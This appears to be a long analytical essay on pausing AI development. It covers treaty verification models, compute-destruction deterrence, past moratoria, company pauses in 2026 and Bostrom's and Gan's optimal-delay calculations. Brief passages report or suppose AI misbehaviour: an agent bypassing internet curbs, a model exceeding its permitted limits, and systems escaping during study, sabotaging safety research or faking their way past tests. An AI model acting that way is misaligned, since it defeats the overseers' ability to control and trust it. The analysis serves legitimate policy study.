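If both countries pause, neither has to worry about the other's open progress, and the pause can last longer than a year. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. Lengthening the joint pause to 24 months cuts the risk to 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country continues its own takeoff, the risk is 79%.

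However, each country may be tempted to advance in secret. Gan's example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both are back to racing. With a probability *p* of getting caught, cheating is worth:

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

This falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 32%. An inspection system can therefore remove the incentive to cheat even if a country that tried to cheat would succeed about two times in three. Someone who thinks one successful violation could kill everyone might want much more certainty that cheating would fail.

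Inspectors need to find the secret project before it catches up with the paused leader. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so a cheating follower needs less and less time. It would take 12 months at the start of the agreement, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. The less time inspectors have, the more the two countries must spend on monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth the cost. In the example this happens once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months:

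| Conditions | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Plan A's long stop would last about 60 months, well beyond anything in the table. An agreement is even harder when both sides have equal computing power. A follower six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for the example's agreement to work even at the start. This matters for Plan A because it lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

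These dates are a poor guide to a real treaty because they depend on the values Gan gives to survival and control, and he states that no evidence guides those values. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his own simulation a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause would still reach the end of takeoff first.

The mechanism that limits a slowdown is more believable than the dates given for it. If computing power grows during a pause, inspectors have to become faster or the agreement becomes less safe. A treaty could make the slowdown last longer by limiting chip production, and cheap monitoring would also help. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

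### Advancing while the treaty holds

The AI Futures Project thinks a treaty could gain years or even decades. It still prefers Plan A to Plan S, a complete stop, largely because it doesn't want people to count on having decades. If a treaty failed after ten years with AI still at today's level, countries could start racing with ten years of overhang and without the safety research that better AI might have done.

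Someone who trusts the treaty to last has less reason to advance AI. If a halt were certain to last 30 years, governments could keep AI at its present level for the first ten and still have 20 years to proceed carefully. They would give up some benefits of better AI but wouldn't risk a sudden race. The same wait looks much worse if the treaty has an even chance of collapsing within ten years.

*AI 2040* estimates a 35–40% chance that an agreement breaks down or badly weakens within five years, and about a 50% chance within ten. These figures imply that the first few years are the most dangerous, because an agreement that survived five years would have only about a one in five chance of failing in the next five.

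*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, points out that AI will be fairly weak at enforcing the treaty at first but should get much better. In the scenario, reliable lie detection eventually makes it very hard for officials to hide cheating. If that happens, letting AI advance would make the treaty more durable and produce more safety research. But it would also bring the world closer to systems that could escape human control, and someone who expects alignment to be very hard may think a more durable treaty isn't worth that risk.

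Secret projects are another reason not to stop AI development completely. If every legal project stops, a hidden one with 100,000 chips may eventually have the best AI in the world, whereas it would probably stay behind if legal projects kept advancing. People who think inspectors would find that many chips worry much less about this.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A is meant to make a broken treaty less dangerous by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres. This resembles mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because neither would survive the retaliation, except that the targets are computers.

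The plan suggests two ways to stop China and the United States from using their new chips to race if the agreement ends. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or each could build its new data centres where the other can easily reach them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the agreement ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its own chips so the United States can't take them. The reverse happens in Mongolia. Both countries lose most of the computing power they built under the agreement.

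Plan A allows huge data centres for alignment research, but these could become "dry tinder" if the deal collapsed. Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts that building so many makes sense only if governments can verify how companies use them and can reliably destroy the centres.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that vulnerable data centres would make the agreement stable. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, when each would bargain for its own interests. So would Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which the agreement needs because of their role in the chip industry.

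The threat is also too drastic for most disputes. If China wanted to raise the limit on AI capability and the United States thought it was too soon, neither would destroy most of its new computing power to win the argument. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how each side can see and destroy the other's chips, but gives almost no procedure for making decisions together. Without such a procedure, an agreement might slowly fall apart even if nobody cheated.

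If the chips were destroyed, researchers' knowledge would remain, along with older chips and any efficient algorithms published under the agreement. Destroying the chips could still allow time to negotiate a new agreement, since replacing the data centres would take far longer than turning them back on.

### Past moratoria and arms treaties

In the 2023 debate, Barnett divided past moratoria into those that were soon lifted and those that became permanent. Two pauses in biology research are examples of the first kind. In 1974, molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in early 1975 a conference at Asilomar replaced the pause with safety rules. The US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014, and allowed funding again in 2017 under a new review process.

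By contrast, the moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982 and planned to review it by 1990, but its members never agreed on a system for resuming the hunt. Norway and Iceland have hunted whales commercially anyway, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

In the cases that ended quickly, scientists and officials agreed on rules for continuing. A halt to AI development could last a long time because nobody can agree on what would make it safe to restart. Barnett sees this as a danger, while someone who thinks alignment is very hard might see it as the main reason to want a halt. The whaling case also suggests that a moratorium can last even if a few countries ignore it. However, whales recover if most countries stop hunting them, while a single country that ignored an AI treaty might build a superintelligence.

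Arms treaties resemble a deal between the United States and China more closely, and several have lasted for decades:

- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, lasted from 1972 until the United States left in 2002 because it wanted to build defences the treaty banned.
- The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.
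- The START agreements on long-range nuclear weapons fell apart after about 30 years.

Thirty years would be enough for Plan A, but not for a halt that lasts until a generation of genetically enhanced researchers grows up. The comparison with arms treaties may also overstate how long an AI treaty would last. A country needs years to design and build new missiles after an arms treaty ends, which gives its rival time to respond, but companies could begin training on idle chips almost as soon as an AI treaty ended.

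Some agreements have lasted without becoming a burden. Gan points to the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country joined to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Industry found substitutes for those chemicals. But a government that thought its rival was about to get superintelligence might not accept any substitute for it.

### Pauses and politics in 2026

AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026, but only briefly and usually after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describe its main pauses. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

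| Company and month | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

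OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its permitted limits in internal tests.

These pauses show that a company can stop important work for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals to agree. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for long enough to lose its lead. They probably also delayed AI by much less time than they lasted, as Lifland estimated for Anthropic's later six-week training delay.

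Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards didn't last as long as some supporters had hoped. The company dropped it in February when it rewrote its responsible scaling policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Someone who wants the leading company to use its lead to slow down could defend the change, since a pause by a company with no lead might only put a less careful one in front. But a rule that applies only to a company with a significant lead won't slow development when the race is close.

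The US government has shown little interest in forcing anyone to slow down. In late September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

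Congress has become more interested in the risk, though from a low base. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* counts 40 members who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, about 7% of the total. There were a handful in early 2023, and the number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. Discussing the risk doesn't mean a member would vote for a slowdown. The essay, written by an AI safety lobbyist, also warns that policymakers may understand a striking new model only as a cybersecurity problem. He found that most of those he met after Anthropic's Mythos came out didn't change their minds about loss of control.

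On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They planned another exchange by November. The incident channel could help them avoid a panic or share evidence that an AI was misaligned. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, so it is far from the agreement Plan A requires.

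### Managing a pause well

If a long pause isn't possible, people might do better to improve a short one. Kwa, who argued for waiting until AI can help with safety research, thinks good management would matter much more than length. He would rather have a late, government-ordered pause last one year under Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety research group Redwood Research, than three years under the average head of an AI company.

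Kwa expects AI to do most of the research during such a pause. How fast it goes would then depend on how capable an AI people dare to use and how well they understand its findings. He illustrates this with guesses about three generations of AI, and the last two columns below work out what it would take to get 40 years' worth of ordinary safety research from each:

| AI used | Speed-up | Existential risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
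|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Strongest | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

A bad manager might use the strongest AI when the weakest would do, or trust a model after ambiguous test results. A good manager might make the weakest AI twice as fast without making it more dangerous. It would then produce the same research in two years, at a total risk of 0.4%. Kwa thinks such choices could change the speed of safety research more than tenfold, and that making a pause ten times as long would take immense political will.

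*The current bottleneck is political will not research* quotes Shlegeris as saying that he used to think fixing misalignment would require a deep new insight. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to carry out. If he is right, a well-run year could achieve a lot.

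But length matters too. By Kwa's own numbers, someone with four years can get all the research from the weakest AI, while someone with one year has to accept six times as much risk or do a quarter of the work. A longer pause also gives managers more time to notice their mistakes.

One commenter rejected the argument on the more basic ground that everyone would probably die as soon as the pause ended, if it had a fixed length and began once AI was powerful enough to help with alignment. On this view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because everyone lives two years longer, and good management makes little difference. Kwa asked whether this meant that alignment was too hard to solve in the time, or that AI would sabotage the work without even a very suspicious manager noticing. The commenter stood by the prediction, most confidently for a pause that ends on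 a set date rather than when the model is aligned.

The objection is strongest against a pause that relies on a lead over a rival, because the time available depends on how quickly the rival catches up. Under an international agreement, a manager who found late in the pause that the AI was scheming could ask for more time, and the other countries would have to decide whether to believe the evidence.

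## Calculating the best delay when the risk is known

Even a government that could maintain a slowdown for as long as it liked would have to decide when to end it. Carlsmith proposes weighing the benefits and harms of each extra year. Someone who knew how risky AI was, how fast research was reducing the risk and how dangerous it was to wait could calculate the best time to end the slowdown. Nobody knows these numbers, but doing the calculation with made-up ones shows which matter most.

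### A minimal model

Suppose people can build a superintelligence whenever they choose, and that it either goes well or kills everyone. Three numbers describe their position:

- *p*₀ is the chance of failure if they launch today.
- *k* is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If *k* is 0.1, the risk falls by roughly a tenth of its current value each year.
- *m* is the yearly hazard of waiting, meaning the chance that something else kills them before the launch.

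Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a model of this kind that Binder published in 2021. If people wait *T* years, they have to survive the wait and then the launch has to succeed:

chance of a good outcome = exp(−*mT*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*kT*))

Call the risk that remains at any moment *p*. Waiting a little longer lowers it at a rate of *kp* a year. But waiting also costs *m*(1 − *p*) a year, because people may die before a launch that would have succeeded. They should keep waiting as long as the first quantity is larger. The two are equal when

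*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

and the risk falls to that level after

*T* = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*₀(*m* + *k*)/*m*)

If the risk is already lower than that, the best delay is zero. The table gives some illustrations for a starting risk of 50%:

| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Best delay if *m* = 0.025 | Best delay if *m* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 170 years |
| 0.1 | 9.2 years | 39 years |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 6.2 years |

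A hazard of 0.025 is roughly the yearly chance of death for someone with 40 years left to live. A hazard of 0.001 matches Carlsmith's estimate of the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI.

In the middle column, the best delay is shortest when research is slowest, because a year of research would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, while the loss from waiting would be more than a whole point. At the middle rate, the best delay is 9.2 years, which brings the risk down to 20%. At the fastest rate, it takes only three years to bring the risk down to about 2%.

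This complicates the hypothesis that people who think alignment is harder want a longer delay. If "harder" means a higher starting risk, the hypothesis holds, since a higher *p*₀ never shortens the best delay. But if "harder" means slower research, the best delay can get longer or shorter. With *m* at 0.025, someone who lowers their estimate of *k* from 1 to 0.1 should want a delay six years longer, but someone who lowers it further to 0.01 should want to launch at once.

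The chance of a good outcome changes little if the delay is a few years too short or too long. In the 9.2-year example, it is about 64% with the best delay and about 61% with a delay of either five or 15 years, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

### Valuing the interests of people now alive

Bostrom uses a fuller version of this model in his paper. He takes a *person-affecting* view, considering only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

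He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's is today, which would give people about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the 40 people have now. This threshold depends largely on medicine stopping ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

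In his timing model, people can also wait for research to make the launch safer. The formula is nearly the same as the minimal one, but it also counts the years people live before the launch and allows for a few deaths afterwards. Some of the best delays are:

| Fall in risk each year | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
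| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom points out that, in the columns, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, and the longest delays come from progress in between. When the starting risk is higher, the longest delay comes at a slower rate of progress.

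The "never" in the top row could not occur in the minimal model, where waiting forever means certain failure. In Bostrom's model, people live another 40 years on average if there is no launch. A launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone would cut that average to 14 years, so if research can't lower the risk, people are better off if the launch never happens.

In the model, launching is still very dangerous even at the best time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. By then, roughly a fifth of those alive at the start have died.

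That last figure also shows a weakness in the model. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would kill about 22% of people within ten years. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to only 0.75% a year, the rate Carlsmith uses. At that rate, only about 7% would die in ten years, or somewhat more as people now alive grew older. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Setting *m* to 0.0075 raises the minimal model's 9.2 years to about 20, but that is too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise a lot over 20 years.

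Bostrom also tries several ways of valuing extra years of life. For a starting risk of 50%, they give these delays, with each row adding to the one above:

| How people value future years | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
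| Each extra year adds less than the one before | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

These choices change the best delay by only a few years when alignment research goes fairly well, but they can turn an immediate launch into a delay of almost three decades when it goes slowly. Two people who agree that alignment research is slow could want very different delays purely because one cares more about the distant future.

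### The safety windfall

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom instead expects moderate safety progress until the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work). He expects a "safety windfall" to follow, with faster progress because researchers can study the real system and use it to help with the work. Progress then slows because they solve the easiest problems first.

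One of his scenarios begins when AGI is already available. The last column works out what happens to a 50% risk:

| Period after AGI | Length | Fall in risk, as a yearly rate | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow progress | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows down.

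The rule from the minimal model explains why. After 1.3 years, a risk that started at 50% has fallen to 26%. Waiting another year would lower it by only about 1.3 percentage points, less than the roughly 1.8 points lost by waiting, so people should launch. A risk that started at 80% is still 42% at that point, so they should also wait through the five years of moderate progress. Bostrom chose the lengths of these periods, so the 1.3 years is largely his guess about how long the windfall lasts.

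Bostrom then lets people choose how fast to reach AGI as well as how long to pause afterwards. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to build AGI at once and launch it 1.3 years later. Researchers make faster progress during the windfall than before it, and by its end the risk is too low to justify waiting more years for moderate progress. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change when AGI arrives by very much, but this reasoning is behind his advice to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

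The first half of the advice doesn't suit everyone. If the risk starts at 80%, the best time to launch is 7.2 years from now, whether AGI would normally take five, ten or 20 years. Someone who expects AGI in five years has no reason to hurry and should pause for 2.2 years once it arrives. Only someone who expects it to take longer than 7.2 years should want to speed up. If the risk starts at 99%, the best time to launch is 10.7 years from now.

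The pause also has to be reasonably safe. Bostrom assumes that the risk from AI itself comes at the moment of launch, but a system capable enough to produce a windfall might escape while researchers study it. He does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. If the yearly death rate doubles, the best pause in the first scenario stays at 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, but falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 80%.

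### Counting future generations

Bostrom originally planned to analyse how timing affects humanity's long-term survival too, but left this for later work. Including it could change the answer completely, because people who die of old age during a delay lose everything, but humanity survives. If the aim is to protect future generations, *m* should therefore include only disasters that could end or permanently cripple civilisation.

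In the minimal model, lowering *m* from 0.025 to 0.001 raises the best delay from 9.2 years to 39. This change has a much larger effect when there is a windfall. With the same four periods after AGI and a starting risk of 50%, it raises the best pause from 1.3 years to about 78. The windfall is still worth having, but people who care mainly about future generations have no reason to end the pause when the windfall ends.

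Bostrom gets a smaller change in the same direction when he assumes that medicine cures ageing before the launch. The best pause for a 50% risk then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discount the future at half the usual rate.

The long delays depend on other existential risks being small. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of other existential risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. In the minimal model, research must also be lowering the risk from AI fast enough for delay to reduce total risk. If other existential risks were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the 39-year delay would shrink to 17 years.

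They also depend on which AI people use while they wait. Kwa guessed that using the strongest AI during a pause might carry an existential risk of 5% a year. Adding that to the 0.1% would cut the best pause after AGI from 78 years back to 1.3, unless people switched the system off and used weaker AI instead. Someone who wants to wait decades for the sake of future generations therefore has a good reason to stop well before AGI, as supporters of a halt propose.

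Bostrom had discussed these ideas before. He notes that in 2003 he showed that even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered existential risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the opposing argument that a person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people now alive.

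In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to counting only people now alive, and mostly only their well-being. Many people want humanity to continue, and he doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

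A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the paper's reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and would probably have caused extinction long ago. Another replied that people act as if they care much more about living relatives than distant descendants, and cited a survey in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The first commenter agreed that people care less about the future than the present, but said this was very different from not minding extinction.

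Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately. On that reading, someone who gives no weight to future people should want his short delays, and anyone who gives them some weight should usually want to wait longer.

### A pause without the windfall

Only a few cases suggest that more capable models make safety research much more productive, so the windfall may be small. In Bostrom's results, people should wait 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, research lowers it by 10% a year, and they value the future as in the last row of the earlier table. If AGI brings a windfall before progress settles at 10% a year, they should wait only 4.1 years. The risk at launch is about 20% in both cases, because the windfall lowers it faster.

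So without a windfall, the case for a brief pause weakens and the case for hurrying to AGI largely disappears. If research is equally productive before and after AGI, the model gives people no reason to postpone their waiting until after AGI. They may have other reasons, such as keeping a lead over a rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which spreads the danger over all of development, finds that postponing a pause is worthwhile only if stronger models make research more productive and knowledge gained early would have lost its value.

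### Badly run pauses

A pause may produce much less safety research than its supporters expect. In the minimal model, suppose people plan a 9.2-year delay because they expect *k* to be 0.1, but it turns out to be 0.01. Their chance of a good outcome is about 43%, compared with the 64% they expected and the 50% they would have had if they had launched immediately. People who care mainly about future generations can tolerate this mistake more easily. With *m* at 0.001, they would plan to wait 39 years and would still have a 64% chance if *k* turned out to be 0.01.

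A short pause could leave people better off than launching at once, even if researchers wasted most of Bostrom's windfall. Waiting 1.3 years reduces the chance that people now alive will live to see the launch by about 3%, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 50% to just over 48%. The full windfall would lower it to 26%.

But a pause can also raise the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. Some are familiar, such as an overhang. He also warns that exempting national security could push AI research into the military, and that regulation could create a lot of paperwork without reducing the danger.

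He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He considers burning a lead relatively attractive, partly because such a pause can't last long. A tightly enforced international ban would leave fewer places for reckless developers to go, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent.

This could happen even if everyone in charge wanted to launch eventually. Bostrom points out that the people deciding may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few more decades may always be in their own interest. When the chosen date arrives, others in the same position will have replaced them and may postpone the launch again. After an unplanned extra century, almost nobody alive today would be left to benefit. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, that century would also reduce humanity's chance of reaching the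 launch by about a tenth.

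## Calculating the best delay when safety progress is uncertain

People who don't know how dangerous AI is, or how fast research is making it safer, can choose a rule for how to respond to new evidence rather than commit to a date in advance.

Suppose an AI system is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 90% risk of catastrophe, and ten years of safety work would cut the 10% risk to about 2% and the 90% risk to 20%. Launching immediately would carry an average risk of 50%. Waiting ten years would lower that to 11%, but much of the wait would be wasted if the system was the safer one. If a test could show which risk the system carried, people could launch the safer system immediately and spend ten years working on the riskier one. The average risk would then be 15%, but the average wait would be only five years.

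### Launching when the tests pass

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a more realistic model of this kind. Bostrom assumes that when AGI arrives, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Safety research then lowers the risk, quickly at first and slowly later. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by 20% since the last test. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.

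A failure makes the riskier starting levels more likely, and a pass makes them less likely. The table works out what people should believe after the first two tests:

| Results so far | Average risk |
|---|---|
| No tests yet | 50% |
| One pass | 24% |
| One failure | 64% |
| Two passes | 13% |
| Two failures | 56% |

The research alone would lower the average to 40% by the time of the first test and 32% by the second. Someone who fixed a launch date in advance would have to act on those averages. With tests, people can launch early if their system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

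In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy delays launch briefly on average, because safety progress is fastest and tests are most frequent in the first months after AGI. People typically launch within a year or two unless the system started out very risky.

However, new evidence soon becomes scarce. If safety progress follows the four periods in the previous section's scenario, the tests come after about two months, seven months, 1.7 years, six years and 17 years. People whose system fails the first three tests must wait more than four years for the next.

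Testing improves the expected outcome compared with the best fixed-length pause, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, though they can usually identify a terrible system.

The model is also optimistic in one way, since it doesn't account for scheming. If a system could fake its way past half the tests it would otherwise fail, passing one test would lower the average risk from 40% to 34% instead of 24%. And testing does no good if a company would launch regardless of the result.

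### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

In Bostrom's model, people know how fast research will make their system safer but not how dangerous it is. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes the danger as given and treats *safety productivity*, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, as the unknown.

Gan imagines a company that, at full speed, uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make AI more capable and 5% to do safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Using the AI Futures Project's figures, Gan assumes that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

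A regulator wants to make two promises:

- **A risk ceiling:** the danger never exceeds about 1.6% per company per month, or 4.8% a month for three companies together.
- **A deadline:** no milestone arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. Takeoff can therefore last at most 30 months.

The regulator has to choose a rule before it knows how productive safety research is. It can guarantee both promises only if they hold at every level of productivity it can't rule out.

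Gan measures danger as a *hazard rate*, the rate at which catastrophe would strike at a given moment if it hadn't happened already. A constant hazard of *λ* a month gives a 1 − e^(−*λ*) chance of catastrophe within the month. Without any safety research, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within the month. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month, so safety research has to cut it 57-fold, or halve it about 5.8 times.

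No experiment has measured how long a halving takes. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that good regulation could cut the total risk from 75% to 40%. He treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to cut the risk that much. A month of research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure he calls the fitted productivity.

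Putting all the company's computing power into safety gives researchers 20 times as much, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so they learn only 2.7 times as fast. The hazard then halves every 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take about 17 months. If research is less productive than this, the time grows in proportion:

| Productivity, compared with the fitted value | Time to halve the hazard | Shortest time to get under the ceiling |
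|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 months | 17 months |
| 0.57 | 5.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 5.9 months | 34 months |
| 0.25 | 11.8 months | 69 months |

A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 therefore can't guarantee keeping both promises under any rule. Pausing, slowing down or doing the research in a different order doesn't help, because at that productivity researchers can't learn the required amount in the 30 months they have.

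Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it assumes that the company spends everything on safety for all 30 months, in which case it would never build the final model.

### Learning first, then catching up

Gan's *learn-then-replay* plan shows that a company can come fairly close to this limit while still developing AI. It has two steps:

1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no progress on capability.
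2. For the next 18 months, it repeats the full-speed path exactly a year late, and puts all the computing power it doesn't need for this into safety.

After a year, the company has four times as much computing power, so the amount that was half its total at the start is now an eighth. The second step therefore leaves seven-eighths for safety.

The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, researchers halve the hazard about 2.8 times in the first year and four times during the replay. They need one more halving than before because the plan also has to cover training a stronger model, which doubles the hazard at the end. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan could keep both.

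At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay would leave a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If productivity is only 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk, and the risk at full speed is slightly above 75% because safety research is weaker.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less than this, since a company could stay just under it for 30 months and still run a total risk of 77%. Learn-then-replay has a far lower total risk because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

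Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of what they would have received over five years. Most of the value comes late because the company's computing power would grow about a thousandfold over the five years.

With better evidence about productivity, customers would lose less under the plan. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then use 39% of its computing power for customers during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1% of five years' value and about half of the first two years' value. If productivity exactly equaled the fitted value, the total risk would again be about 8%.

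### A risk cap can come too late

A regulator could simply set the ceiling and let the company decide how to meet it. Gan simulates a company that continues at full speed until its hazard reaches the limit, which happens after about 13 months. It then slows down just enough to stay at the limit and moves the computing power it saves into safety research:

| Productivity, compared with the fitted value | Risk at full speed | Risk under the ceiling | Longest delay |
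|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 94% | 88% | 33 months |
| 0.25 | 98% | 99% | 76 months |

The ceiling does little to reduce risk here because the company starts its extra safety research so late. In the last row, it even slightly raises the total risk because the company spends so many extra months close to the limit.

Fixed shares of computing power do much better at the fitted productivity. If the company must use 25% of its computing power for safety and at most 7.7% for capability, it finishes a year late and the risk falls to about 16%. The delay doesn't depend on how productive safety research is, so the finish date is certain but the risk is not. The ceiling limits the monthly risk but leaves the finish date uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, even fixed shares raise the total risk by about five percentage points, because the company spends longer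 running dangerous models.

These results count against the AI Futures Project's preference for a risk cap over fixed shares, but they depend on when safety research is most productive. Gan compares the rules in ten versions of the model, each with a year's delay. The shares lower the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points. The cap's effect ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall, and the cap beats the shares in only two versions. In one, safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and in the other, as computing power grows. The project expects late research to be especially productive, so its preference for a cap fits its assumptions.

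The simulation is also a poor test of a well-run cap, because a company that expected to reach its limit could start safety research earlier, as learn-then-replay requires.

### Why the best pause uses the whole lead or none of it

Gan also considers a company that pauses once and then continues on its original path. If the only aim is to minimise the risk of catastrophe during takeoff, the company's best option is either to pause for its whole lead or not to pause at all.

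In the simplest version, where what researchers learn stays useful as AI improves, a pause lowers the total hazard by:

(*mA* − *w*) × (1 − e^(−*mδ*)) ÷ *m*

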